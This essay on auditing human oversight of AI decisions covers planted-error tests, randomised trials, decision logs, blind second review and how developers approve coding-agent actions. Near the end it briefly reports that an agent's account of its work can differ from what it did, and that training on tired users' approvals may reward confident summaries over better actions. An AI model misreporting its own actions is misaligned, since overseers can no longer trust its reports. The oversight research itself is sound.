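Caseworkers can know that they are being tested, as long as they don't know where the errors are. Testing them without their knowledge would give the most natural results, but it is hard to justify at work, and caseworkers who discover it may stop trusting both the auditor and the system. The airport's screeners knew that projections were used to monitor their performance. The office could announce that planted errors may appear at any time over the next six months and explain what will happen to the results.

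People who expect errors may look harder, so the measured detection rate could be too high. A long test period should reduce this effect, since few people can stay extra alert for six months. Warning people about errors doesn't necessarily invalidate a test either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for sonographers, cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

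Consent is a weak safeguard when an employer asks for it. A caseworker may agree because she fears that refusing will look suspicious. The office should therefore settle the rules with staff representatives beforehand, and an outside auditor should keep the names. Applicants haven't agreed to an experiment, which is another reason to use fictional people or closed files with the personal details changed.

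### Scores that count against staff

Managers will want to know which overseers missed the most errors, as they routinely do with security screeners in aviation. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

The scores are often too imprecise for that. Buser and colleagues measured their reliability, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that comes from real differences rather than chance. They cite guidance that reliability should be at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 projections per screener, depending on the half-year. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners had seen too few. If the benefits office also needed 159 per person, a caseworker who met one planted error a week would need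 about three years to get a score that reliable.

Luck also matters because some errors are harder to spot than others. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) recommends pooling plenty of data and allowing for the difficulty of each image. Two caseworkers can't be compared if one got obvious payslip errors and the other got subtle ones.

Penalties could also distort the test. If caseworkers lose a bonus for every planted error they miss, and nobody counts false overrides, their safest course is to reject any AI recommendation that looks slightly odd. More applicants would then get wrong decisions while the detection rate improved.

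The simplest remedy is to report results for the whole group and by type of error, and to give individual results only to the caseworker concerned. If seven of the twelve caseworkers miss the same error, the cause is more likely to be the screen, the training or the workload than carelessness. An office that insists on using individual scores should use them only to decide who is offered training, and only after each caseworker has been tested on enough planted errors of comparable difficulty.

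### Staff who recognise the test

Overseers can sometimes tell that an item was planted. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, screeners judged that 34% of the projected images in a representative sample contained visual artifacts, an unrealistic scenario or both. Planted errors in text can also stand out. For *Beyond Imitation* (2026), an AI model planted contradictions in research papers. Human raters checked 50 of the contradictions and found that 34% didn't flow coherently from the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

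A caseworker who recognises a planted error by its clumsy wording can pass the test without being able to catch errors in real applicants' files. Before the test, the auditor can give a mix of real and planted files to a few people who aren't taking part and ask them to guess which are planted. If they do clearly better than chance, the auditor should rewrite the planted files they recognised.

Even good test items can become too easy over time. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate rose over the four years to more than 90%. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images. Each image library held about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least 10% of them every year. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations, and they recommend replacing more images, starting with the easiest, when the average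 approaches 90%.

The benefits office will have far fewer than 1,000 planted errors, and its twelve caseworkers eat lunch together, so they will soon all hear about the cleaner with the misread tax return. The auditor should give caseworkers different versions of a planted case and retire each version after its debrief. Saving some new errors for later rounds also helps. If caseworkers catch 80% of the old errors and 55% of equally difficult new ones, they have probably learned to recognize the old ones.

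## Experiments that compare oversight arrangements

A test with planted errors can show that the benefits office's caseworkers catch 60% of wrong recommendations. But someone has to compare different arrangements to find out whether the caseworkers would catch more with a different screen, better training, shorter shifts or a rule that they decide before seeing the recommendation.

Suppose the office introduces a new screen in March, and the detection rate rises from 60% to 70%. The screen may have caused the rise, but March's errors may have been easier to spot, or fewer people may have applied, giving caseworkers more time. Random assignment accounts for all such explanations, including those nobody has thought of. If a coin toss decides which caseworkers get the new screen, the two groups differ only in their screens and by chance, and a statistician can calculate how large a difference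 chance is likely to produce.

The experiment only shows how the arrangements compare, though. If caseworkers catch 20% of errors with the old screen and 30% with the new one, the new screen is better, but they still miss most errors.

### Designing the comparison

Researchers call each arrangement in an experiment an arm. One arm should be the office's current arrangement, and each of the others should usually differ from it in one respect. If the office tests a new screen, a training course and ten extra minutes per file as a package, it won't learn which helped. To test two changes both separately and together, it needs four arms: neither change, each change alone, and both. The arm with both changes shows whether one works only in combination with the other.

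Changing one part of an oversight arrangement can change others. Caseworkers who must record their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation will probably spend longer on each file, so any improvement could come from the extra time. To test this, the auditor can add a group of caseworkers who get the extra time but see the recommendation first.

The arms of an experiment also have to fit its question. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, compared physicians who received some wrong AI advice with physicians who received only correct advice. That design measures the damage wrong advice does. An office choosing between two screens needs wrong recommendations in both arms, so that it can compare how well people catch them with each screen.

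The auditor can randomise people, cases or periods of time. She has to randomise training by person, because its effects carry over from one file to the next. A screen layout can vary by file, so that each caseworker uses the new layout on a random half of her files and the old one on the rest. This removes differences between caseworkers from the comparison. But if a caseworker learns from the new layout to check the payslips first, she may start doing so with the old one too, and the experiment will understate the benefit. For a staffing rule such as shorter shifts, the auditor could randomise days or weeks.

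Randomising only twelve caseworkers gives a rough answer, however many files they review. There are 924 ways to split them into two groups of six. Suppose the six who took the course have an average detection rate 15 percentage points higher than the other six. If the course had no effect, each caseworker would have had the same detection rate in either group, so the auditor can calculate the difference for all 924 splits. If the "trained" group leads by at least 15 points in 30 of them, chance alone would produce a lead this large about 3% of the time.

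The main outcome should include both detections and false overrides. Caseworkers will know which screen they have, but the people who determine the correct decision for each file shouldn't know which arm it came from.

Preregistration means filing a dated plan before collecting any data. The plan states the arms, the main outcome and the analysis. This matters because an experiment produces many numbers. If the auditor compares two equally good screens on 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a "significant" difference by luck, the chance of at least one such difference is 64%. An office that has paid for the new screen will be tempted to report that difference.

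### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Asking people to form their own view first, a popular remedy for automation bias, didn't help in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 13 November 2026). In the last stage, participants who judged first scored 52%, against 65% for the rest.

Commentary on the experiment includes Neely (2026), *A human in the loop is not a control*. Neely's figures for the fall in the system's reliability (from 90% to 0%), the initial accuracy (about 81%) and the two groups' scores match the paper. The figure of about 58% for all participants in the last stage is the average of those two scores if the groups were equal in size. Neely calls all 48 participants physicians, but some were final-year medical students.

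Each sound was either normal or abnormal, and the AI system was always wrong in the last stage, so participants were right in that stage exactly when they rejected its answer. Their accuracy in that stage is therefore their detection rate, and random guessing would have scored 50%. The false override rate can't be measured from this stage because the AI system gave no correct answers.

The comparison between the two orders of work is more informative than the fall from 81% to 58%. Reliability only ever went down, so tiredness may have contributed to the fall. Neely also mentions that the experimenters deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in the last stage, which could have made the sounds harder to judge even without the AI system.

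So the experiment does not support judging first. It is only weak evidence that judging first does harm, because each group had only 24 people and the 13-point gap comes from a stage in which the system failed completely, whereas 95% of recommendations in the benefits office are correct.

According to Neely, only 12.5% of participants (six people) mentioned without being asked that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. A caseworker may therefore reject several wrong recommendations without realising that the system has developed a fault. Scoring only individual decisions would not reveal this, so the auditor should also ask participants whether the system changed, and compare their answers with those of people whose system did not change.

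### Fair and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment on whether human overseers prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for a job. They also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, which the "fair" models left out. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

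Finally, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 of the professionals worked without AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid each professional according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

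The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI's overall grades for two applicants differed by two points, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed who got chosen:

| Arm | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Choices favoured women | Choices favoured Germans |
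| Fair AI | The gender gap disappeared | The bias remained |
| Generic AI | Choices favoured men | Choices favoured Germans |

A high override rate is poor evidence that overseers have removed a system's bias. The professionals went against the AI often enough that an auditor might have concluded they were exercising independent judgement, yet the generic AI reversed the direction of the gender gap.

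Gaudeul and colleagues also checked whether people would use AI advice as a starting point for discriminating more precisely, and found no sign of this. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three arms.

In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Joint Research Centre concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim is well supported, but people who often reject a biased system's choices probably pass on less of its bias than automatic acceptance would. The paper compares professionals working with and without AI, but doesn't report what would have happened if the generic AI had made every choice alone, so it is hard to tell how much of its bias they removed.

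The payments may also have affected the result, because following either AI would have earned most participants more than their own choices did, and nobody earned anything for being fair. These incentives may be realistic, since in follow-up interviews professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. But the result could differ in an office that rewards caseworkers for spotting unfair recommendations.

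Gaudeul and colleagues also don't explain in their account of the method how they divided participants among the arms. They preregistered their hypotheses and drew participants at random from panels of professionals. Random sampling helps to make the sample representative, but the arms are only comparable if participants were also assigned to them at random. The arms are nearly equal in size within each country and profession, which suggests that the researchers used a deliberate procedure but doesn't prove that it was random.

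The interviewees asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been correct. Either would be a good change to test in an experiment at the benefits office.

### Risk scores in a Wisconsin court

Staged tasks don't show what people do when someone's freedom depends on their decision. Researchers ran an experiment in real court hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where an official decides whether to release an arrested person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. A scoring formula called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The official saw the scores and the recommendation in a randomly selected half of the hearings.

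*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,891 first-arrest cases from this trial to compare decisions made with and without the recommendation. The researchers can't count the unnecessary bail decisions, because when a judge demands cash bail, nobody finds out whether the person would have behaved well on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

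The benefits office has the same problem when it refuses people and never hears from them again. Random assignment offers a way around it. Suppose the office randomly sends 500 files to each of two arms, then checks every application it granted:

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 400 | 410 |
| Granted to entitled applicants | 380 | 395 |
| Granted to applicants who weren't entitled | 20 | 15 |

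Nobody knows how many entitled applicants each arm refused, but the difference between the arms can be estimated. The files were assigned at random, so both arms should have started with about the same number of entitled applicants. Arm B granted support to 15 more of them, so it must have wrongly refused about 15 fewer. It also made five fewer wrongful grants, which brings the difference to about 20 fewer wrong decisions.

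This method works only if the arrangement affects outcomes through the decision alone. In the court trial, that meant assuming arrested people didn't know whether the judge had seen a score. It also assumes that scores in one case don't affect the next, so Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests.

Showing the judge the PSA's recommendation reduced disagreement with it from about 30% of cases to 25%. But the decisions didn't become significantly more accurate, and there was no clear sign that the judge chose the right recommendations to override. Still, with or without the scores, the judge demanded unnecessary cash bail less often than the court would have if it had simply followed the PSA.

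These were interim results based on around 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe them in the version published in 2025 as an illustration of their method. The summary of the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), gives similar results. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% of cases ended in signature bonds when officials had the PSA, compared with 58% when they didn't. Yet 28% of all people in the PSA group committed new crimes before their cases ended, compared with 27% in the other group. There were no significant differences in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness either.

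Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If the second explanation is right, even excellent advice could hardly have reduced crime. Measuring both decisions and crime is worthwhile, because an auditor who had measured only how decisions changed would have reported an effect, and one who had measured only crime might have blamed the officials.

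The PSA is a simple formula, so these results don't show how officials would respond to a more accurate system. But they are consistent with *Man and Machine (2026)*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, which found that AI has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### People and AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the most-cited summary of experiments on people working with AI. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Because the experiments used different scales, the paper converts each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

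In October 2026 the same team published a successor, covering only generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. The findings are similar:

| Synthesis | Person with AI, compared with person alone | Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| 2026 | 0.53 | −0.35 |

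On average, AI helped people, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The second comparison in the 2026 synthesis is less certain because only 171 results came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. The AI agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

The averages hide large differences. In the 2024 synthesis, combinations beat both parties when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46) and fell short when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

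| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Human-AI combinations showed a performance loss when people chose between fixed options (−0.27), as caseworkers do, but not when they created something, such as a text or an image.

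The office fits the first row if every mistake counts equally, but not if wrongful refusals count ten times as much, because the caseworkers alone then do better than the system. Most experiments score accuracy or speed rather than harm to an applicant, so an auditor should be careful about applying the pattern.

The overall loss may also depend on when the studies were done. *Confirmation bias (2025)* points out that the 2024 synthesis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022–23. But the 2026 synthesis weakens the case that newer AI has solved the problem.

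In nearly all the systems in the 2024 synthesis, a person made the decision after seeing the AI's output. Giving people and AI different parts of a task may be more promising. Experiments that did this showed better results on both comparisons in the 2026 synthesis. They also differed in other ways, so the office would need to run its own experiment. It could, for instance, test having the system calculate income while caseworkers judge whether someone has looked hard enough for a job.

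### Explanations and feedback

The evidence that explanations help oversight is mixed, though providers often present them as an aid to it. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference. Their 2026 synthesis found that AI help improved people's performance over working unaided by more when it included explanations, but that comparison doesn't show whether people caught more of the AI's mistakes.

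An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Among laypeople, explanations written by a language model improved diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians didn't show this pattern. A provider that tests its explanations on volunteers may therefore learn little about how they affect experienced caseworkers.

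Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. They re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 synthesis. The typical study had one session, 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. When people got explanations without feedback, human–AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people got both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.3), but its uncertainty interval included zero.

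This idea is attractive for the office because caseworkers rarely learn what happened after a decision. But only ten of the 74 papers had conditions with feedback, and none of those ten randomly varied it. The studies with feedback may have used easier tasks or more motivated participants. Berger and colleagues found an effect in the same direction when they adjusted for other recorded differences one at a time, but they too call for experiments that vary feedback directly. The four-arm design would suit such an experiment, with one arm each for explanations alone, feedback alone, both, and neither.

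### What to borrow and what to test

Published experiments are more useful for refuting general claims about oversight than for showing that it works in a particular office. If a provider says that human review rules out discrimination, an auditor can reject the claim as stated on the strength of the Joint Research Centre's results. If the provider cites an experiment in which an explanation screen improved oversight, the auditor still has to check whether the experiment included wrong outputs, counted false overrides, and used people and errors like the office's. Effects can also change outside the laboratory.

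| Decision at the office | What an auditor can take from published work | What the office has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Should caseworkers judge first? | No reason to assume that it helps | Both orders, on the office's own types of file |
| Should the screen explain recommendations? | A reason to try feedback alongside explanations | Detections and false overrides in all four arms |
| Will review remove bias? | Overrides alone don't show that it will | Decisions for each group, with and without the system |
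| Does review improve on the system alone? | It often doesn't when the system is more accurate | Both error types, weighted by harm |

Auditors can also use the same methods. To test whether caseworkers catch more errors when they judge an application before seeing the recommendation, the office could have six randomly chosen caseworkers judge first for a month while the other six see the recommendation first, then swap the groups. Both groups would review fictional applications with planted errors, under the same time limit. Swapping lets the auditor compare each caseworker's results under both orders, and having half of them start with each order keeps any general improvement over the two months from favouring either one. Some caseworkers may keep checking the payslips first after the swap out of habit, so the auditor should also report the first month separately.

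## What records of live use can show

Planted errors and experiments need fictional files, staff time and someone to design them, while the benefits office's software already records every real decision. An auditor can learn a lot from these logs about what caseworkers did, but much less about whether their decisions were right.

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How often caseworkers departed from the recommendation | Whether they were right to |
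| Time per decision | If very short, that nobody read the file | If long, whether anyone was reading |
| Documents opened | Which evidence a caseworker never looked at | Whether she read what she opened |
| Written reasons | That she gave a reason, which the auditor can compare with the file | Whether it was her real reason |
| Differences between caseworkers | That some override more readily, if they get similar files | Who is right |
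| Appeals upheld | That a wrong decision got past review | How many wrong decisions nobody appealed |
| Incidents reported | That someone noticed a problem and reported it | How many problems nobody noticed, or dared to report |

Records of live use are often better evidence that oversight failed than that it worked. A caseworker who approved a 40-page file in eight seconds didn't read it. If she took ten minutes, she may have studied the file or been away from her desk.

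Each caseworker overrides few recommendations a month, so their counts can differ widely by chance. If all twelve were equally inclined to override one recommendation in eight, each would override about ten of her 83 files a month on average, but most of their counts would fall anywhere between about five and 16. The comparison also works only if the office assigns files at random, because a caseworker who gets all the self-employed applicants should probably override more often than the rest.

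Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest tracking how reviewers' behavior changes over time. They would worry if reviewers spend less time per decision while approving just as often, spend no more time on complicated cases than on simple ones, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These are sensible warning signs, but they come from a position paper that doesn't test them. A caseworker will also speed up as she gets better at her job, so someone has to look at the files she approved quickly to find out whether she has become more skilled or less careful.

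### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose two benefits offices each handle 1,000 applications a month and override 1% of recommendations. Their logs could look identical even though the first has careless caseworkers and the second has an accurate system:

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 10 |
| Overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Overrides that were right | 5 | 9 |
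| Wrong recommendations approved | 45 | 1 |
| Detection rate | 10% | 90% |

In the first office, review changes which applicants get a wrong decision, but the number stays at 50. A higher override rate wouldn't show that review works either, since the extra overrides could be wrong.

An auditor can tell the two offices apart by having a second person independently review some of the files. With only ten overrides, the reviewer can check them all, along with a random fifth of the 990 approvals. Among those 198 approvals, the reviewer should find about nine wrong ones in the first office and probably none in the second.

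The sample has to include approvals because they contain the missed errors. An office would learn nothing about its detection rate if it reviewed only its overrides, as it may be tempted to do because they are fewer and come with written reasons.

An auditor who samples overrides and approvals at different rates has to correct for the difference. Suppose that in a month with 125 overrides and 875 approvals, she draws 50 overrides and 175 approvals at random. The second reviewer agrees with 12 of the 50 overrides and finds four errors among the 175 approvals. The auditor drew two in five overrides, so the 12 represent 30. She drew one in five approvals, so the four represent 20. The estimated detection rate is therefore 30 out of 50 errors, or 60%. Without the correction, she would have divided 12 by 16 and reported 75%.

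The estimate is still rough because it depends on finding only four wrong approvals. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so the auditor should combine several months of data before drawing firm conclusions. She can sample some approvals more heavily, such as refusals or decisions made in under a minute, as long as every file has some chance of selection and she corrects for the different sampling rates.

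### Keeping the second reviewer independent

The second reviewer should decide each case as if nobody had decided it before. The auditor gives her a copy of the file without the system's recommendation, the caseworker's decision, the reasons or any names, and mixes overrides and approvals in random order. The copy should contain only the evidence available on the day of the original decision, since an appeal letter dated two months later would reveal what was decided. The reviewer grants or refuses each application, and the auditor then compares the answers.

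This protects against automation bias and deference to a colleague. A reviewer from another office would be even better, because she is less likely to recognise a case.

Blinding the second reviewer doesn't help when nothing in the file reveals the system's error, as with the outdated address register, because she will make the same mistake as the caseworker. For part of the sample, she should therefore phone applicants or check their circumstances against other sources.

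The auditor also needs to know how far the second reviewer can be trusted, so a third person should decide some of the same files, equally blind. The share on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers each decide 200 files and each refuses 20. They refuse ten of the same applicants, grant support to 170 of the same applicants and disagree about the other 20. They agree on 90% of files, which sounds excellent, but two people who each refused 10% at random would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

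κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The reviewers agreed on only ten of the 30 applicants whom at least one of them refused.

When errors are rare, even a good reviewer can make them seem more common than they are. Of the 175 sampled approvals, 171 were right. If the second reviewer gets 3% of those wrong, she will report about five errors that don't exist, as well as the four that do. So an auditor shouldn't treat her answers as the ground truth. A third person should examine every file on which she and the caseworker disagree, with both sets of reasons but without knowing who wrote which. Some cases will remain disputed, and the auditor should report them separately.

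Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own decision before they see the system's, partly because this leaves an audit trail. Judging first didn't help in the heart-sound experiment, so the office might try it on a small random share of files before requiring it for all of them.

### What the software has to record

A second review is only possible if someone can reconstruct the decision. For each file, the log needs:

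- the evidence as it stood at the time, or a reliable link to it;
- the version of the system, its recommendation and anything else the screen displayed;
- a code for the caseworker, the documents she opened, and when she opened the file and decided;
- her decision and reasons, whether she approved or overrode the recommendation;
- any later change, such as a supervisor's reversal or a successful appeal.

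ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft numbered 24970, is one of two draft standards on logging and covers AI system logs in general. Its typical log entry has a timestamp, an identifier for whoever or whatever produced the entry, a code for the type of event and the data itself. Its examples of events include a "user override event". The draft also has a clause on human oversight as a trigger for logging, and it requires logging functions to let people trace connections between entries where this is relevant, feasible and necessary to manage risk. Tracing these connections helps with second review, because an override is hard to judge without the recommendation it replaced. Second reviewers also need logs of approvals, because they would have no approvals to sample if an office logged only its overrides.

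prEN 18229-1, the European draft on logging, refers to the ISO/IEC draft for some of its requirements and ties logging to the AI Act. It is primarily for providers. One stated purpose of the logs is to help deployers monitor the system, but in the context of the Act's record-keeping article, the draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the *system* was functioning, well enough to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition and still leave out whether the caseworker opened the payslips. The contents list has a heading for people involved in review, but only in the part on remote biometric identification. The benefits office should therefore write the fields it needs into its contract with the provider.

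The draft is stricter about how long to keep logs. Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, logs must be kept until the harm can be identified and traced to its cause. If a family loses its home after a wrongful refusal, that could take longer than the six-month minimum that Article 26 generally sets.

Neither standard was final in June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, and prEN 18229-1 had just entered public enquiry, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. The details above come from the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, so an auditor should check them against the final text.

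### Agents that ask for permission

A caseworker typically reviews about four files a day, but someone who supervises an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, may have to approve dozens of actions in an afternoon. Coding agents are the best-documented case. They may ask the developer for permission before running a command or changing a file, and the companies that make them can count the answers.

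Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rate in Amazon's Kiro was nearly the same, at 97.1% over one week, according to Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026). Users also started 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions and 13.4% of Kiro sessions with approvals switched off.

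Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a route to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But the approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is tired, for the same reason that a 1% override rate doesn't prove carelessness. Most commands are probably harmless. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 agent actions would have required a user's approval. A separate AI agent reviewed the 720 instead and approved 713 of them, or 99%. Software doesn't get bored after the first hundred requests, so a very high approval rate can come from something other than fatigue. (It could also come from a reviewer that is too lenient.)

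Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't accept everything by reflex. The rejection rate is weaker evidence that they neglect the individual commands, since a developer may reject a safe and sensible plan when she prefers another approach.

In one experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the request changed, so approving it did no damage. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. As a planted error test, this experiment supports the claim about inattention in a way that the 97% figure can't.

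The experiment has limits. Anthropic used the result to argue for replacing users' approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic doesn't report the false override rates, meaning how often the testers or the automated check refused harmless commands in the experiment. The decline over a session fits the idea of fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest.

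In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but not every interruption is oversight. Users most often interrupted to provide missing context or corrections (32%), while 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from the others to begin with.

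Surveys help to explain the numbers, although they rely on what people say about themselves. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they supervise coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for the rest was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. These approvals matter because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely than others to approve actions this way (70% against 43%). Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so many organisations would have no such records to show an auditor.

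Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that permission decisions depend heavily on context, such as whether an action fits the task and where the agent is running. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may be worn out. A log entry with only the command and the word "approved" is therefore not enough for an audit. A second reviewer would also need the user's instructions and a description of the environment, because deleting a folder may be fine on a test machine but disastrous on a live server.

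Approvals can also cover more than one action. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. One click could authorise many commands that nobody reviewed. The log should record the scope of each approval and link it to every action it authorised. It should also contain the actions themselves, because an agent's account of its work can differ from what it did, according to evidence cited by Mitchell and colleagues.

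The auditor can then sample approved actions for second review, as at the benefits office, but a simple random sample would consist mostly of trivial actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it saw through its public programming interface were irreversible. If approvals had the same mix, a sample of 1,000 would include about eight irreversible actions. It makes sense to review all or most of the irreversible actions and only a small share of the rest.

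### Surveillance and overrides for show

A log detailed enough for all this also records twelve people's working days in detail. Mitchell and colleagues call such monitoring a form of workplace surveillance and warn that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. A caseworker who knows that her manager can see every pause may take fewer breaks, or avoid the slow, difficult files that most need attention.

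The office can limit the damage by recording less. The auditor needs to know whether a caseworker opened the payslips, but not how she moved her mouse. The office can replace names with codes in the auditor's copy, though in a team of twelve a manager could often guess from the shifts who "caseworker 7" is. An outside auditor should therefore hold the detailed records, as with the results of planted errors. The office could also delete the records of caseworkers' behaviour sooner than the records of their decisions, which it may need for appeals. Second reviews also affect applicants' privacy, because another stranger sees their bank statements.

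Even a well-protected measure can stop working once people have a reason to improve it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the office manager learns that 5% of recommendations are wrong and tells caseworkers to override 5%. They could meet the target without reading anything by overriding 50 of 1,000 files at random. Two or three overrides would be right and the rest wrong, so the office would send out about 95 wrong decisions instead of the 50 it would have sent without any review. More cautious caseworkers might change a payment by one euro and log it as an override. Caseworkers can meet targets for time per decision just as easily by leaving the file open.

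A second review can expose some of this. If caseworkers chose overrides at random, about 5% would be right, whereas 24% were right in the month with 125 overrides. The auditor can also separately count the overrides that changed whether an applicant got support, or changed the amount by more than a trivial sum. But the office shouldn't set a target for agreement with the second reviewer, because caseworkers could meet it by overriding only the most obvious errors.

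Developers can create a similar problem by training an agent on users' approvals. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, this training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. The approval rate could then rise even though the agent's actions had not improved.

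## When a test result holds in live use

Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers catch 60% of the planted errors in a test. That figure probably overstates the share of the system's real errors they catch on an ordinary working day. Errors may be more common in the test than at work, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Caseworkers may also try harder when someone is scoring them and stay fresher in a short session.

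### Rare errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one and 30% when 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's response criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, meaning they needed more evidence before they reported a target. Their sensitivity did not change significantly. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects, which can be a sign of publication bias.

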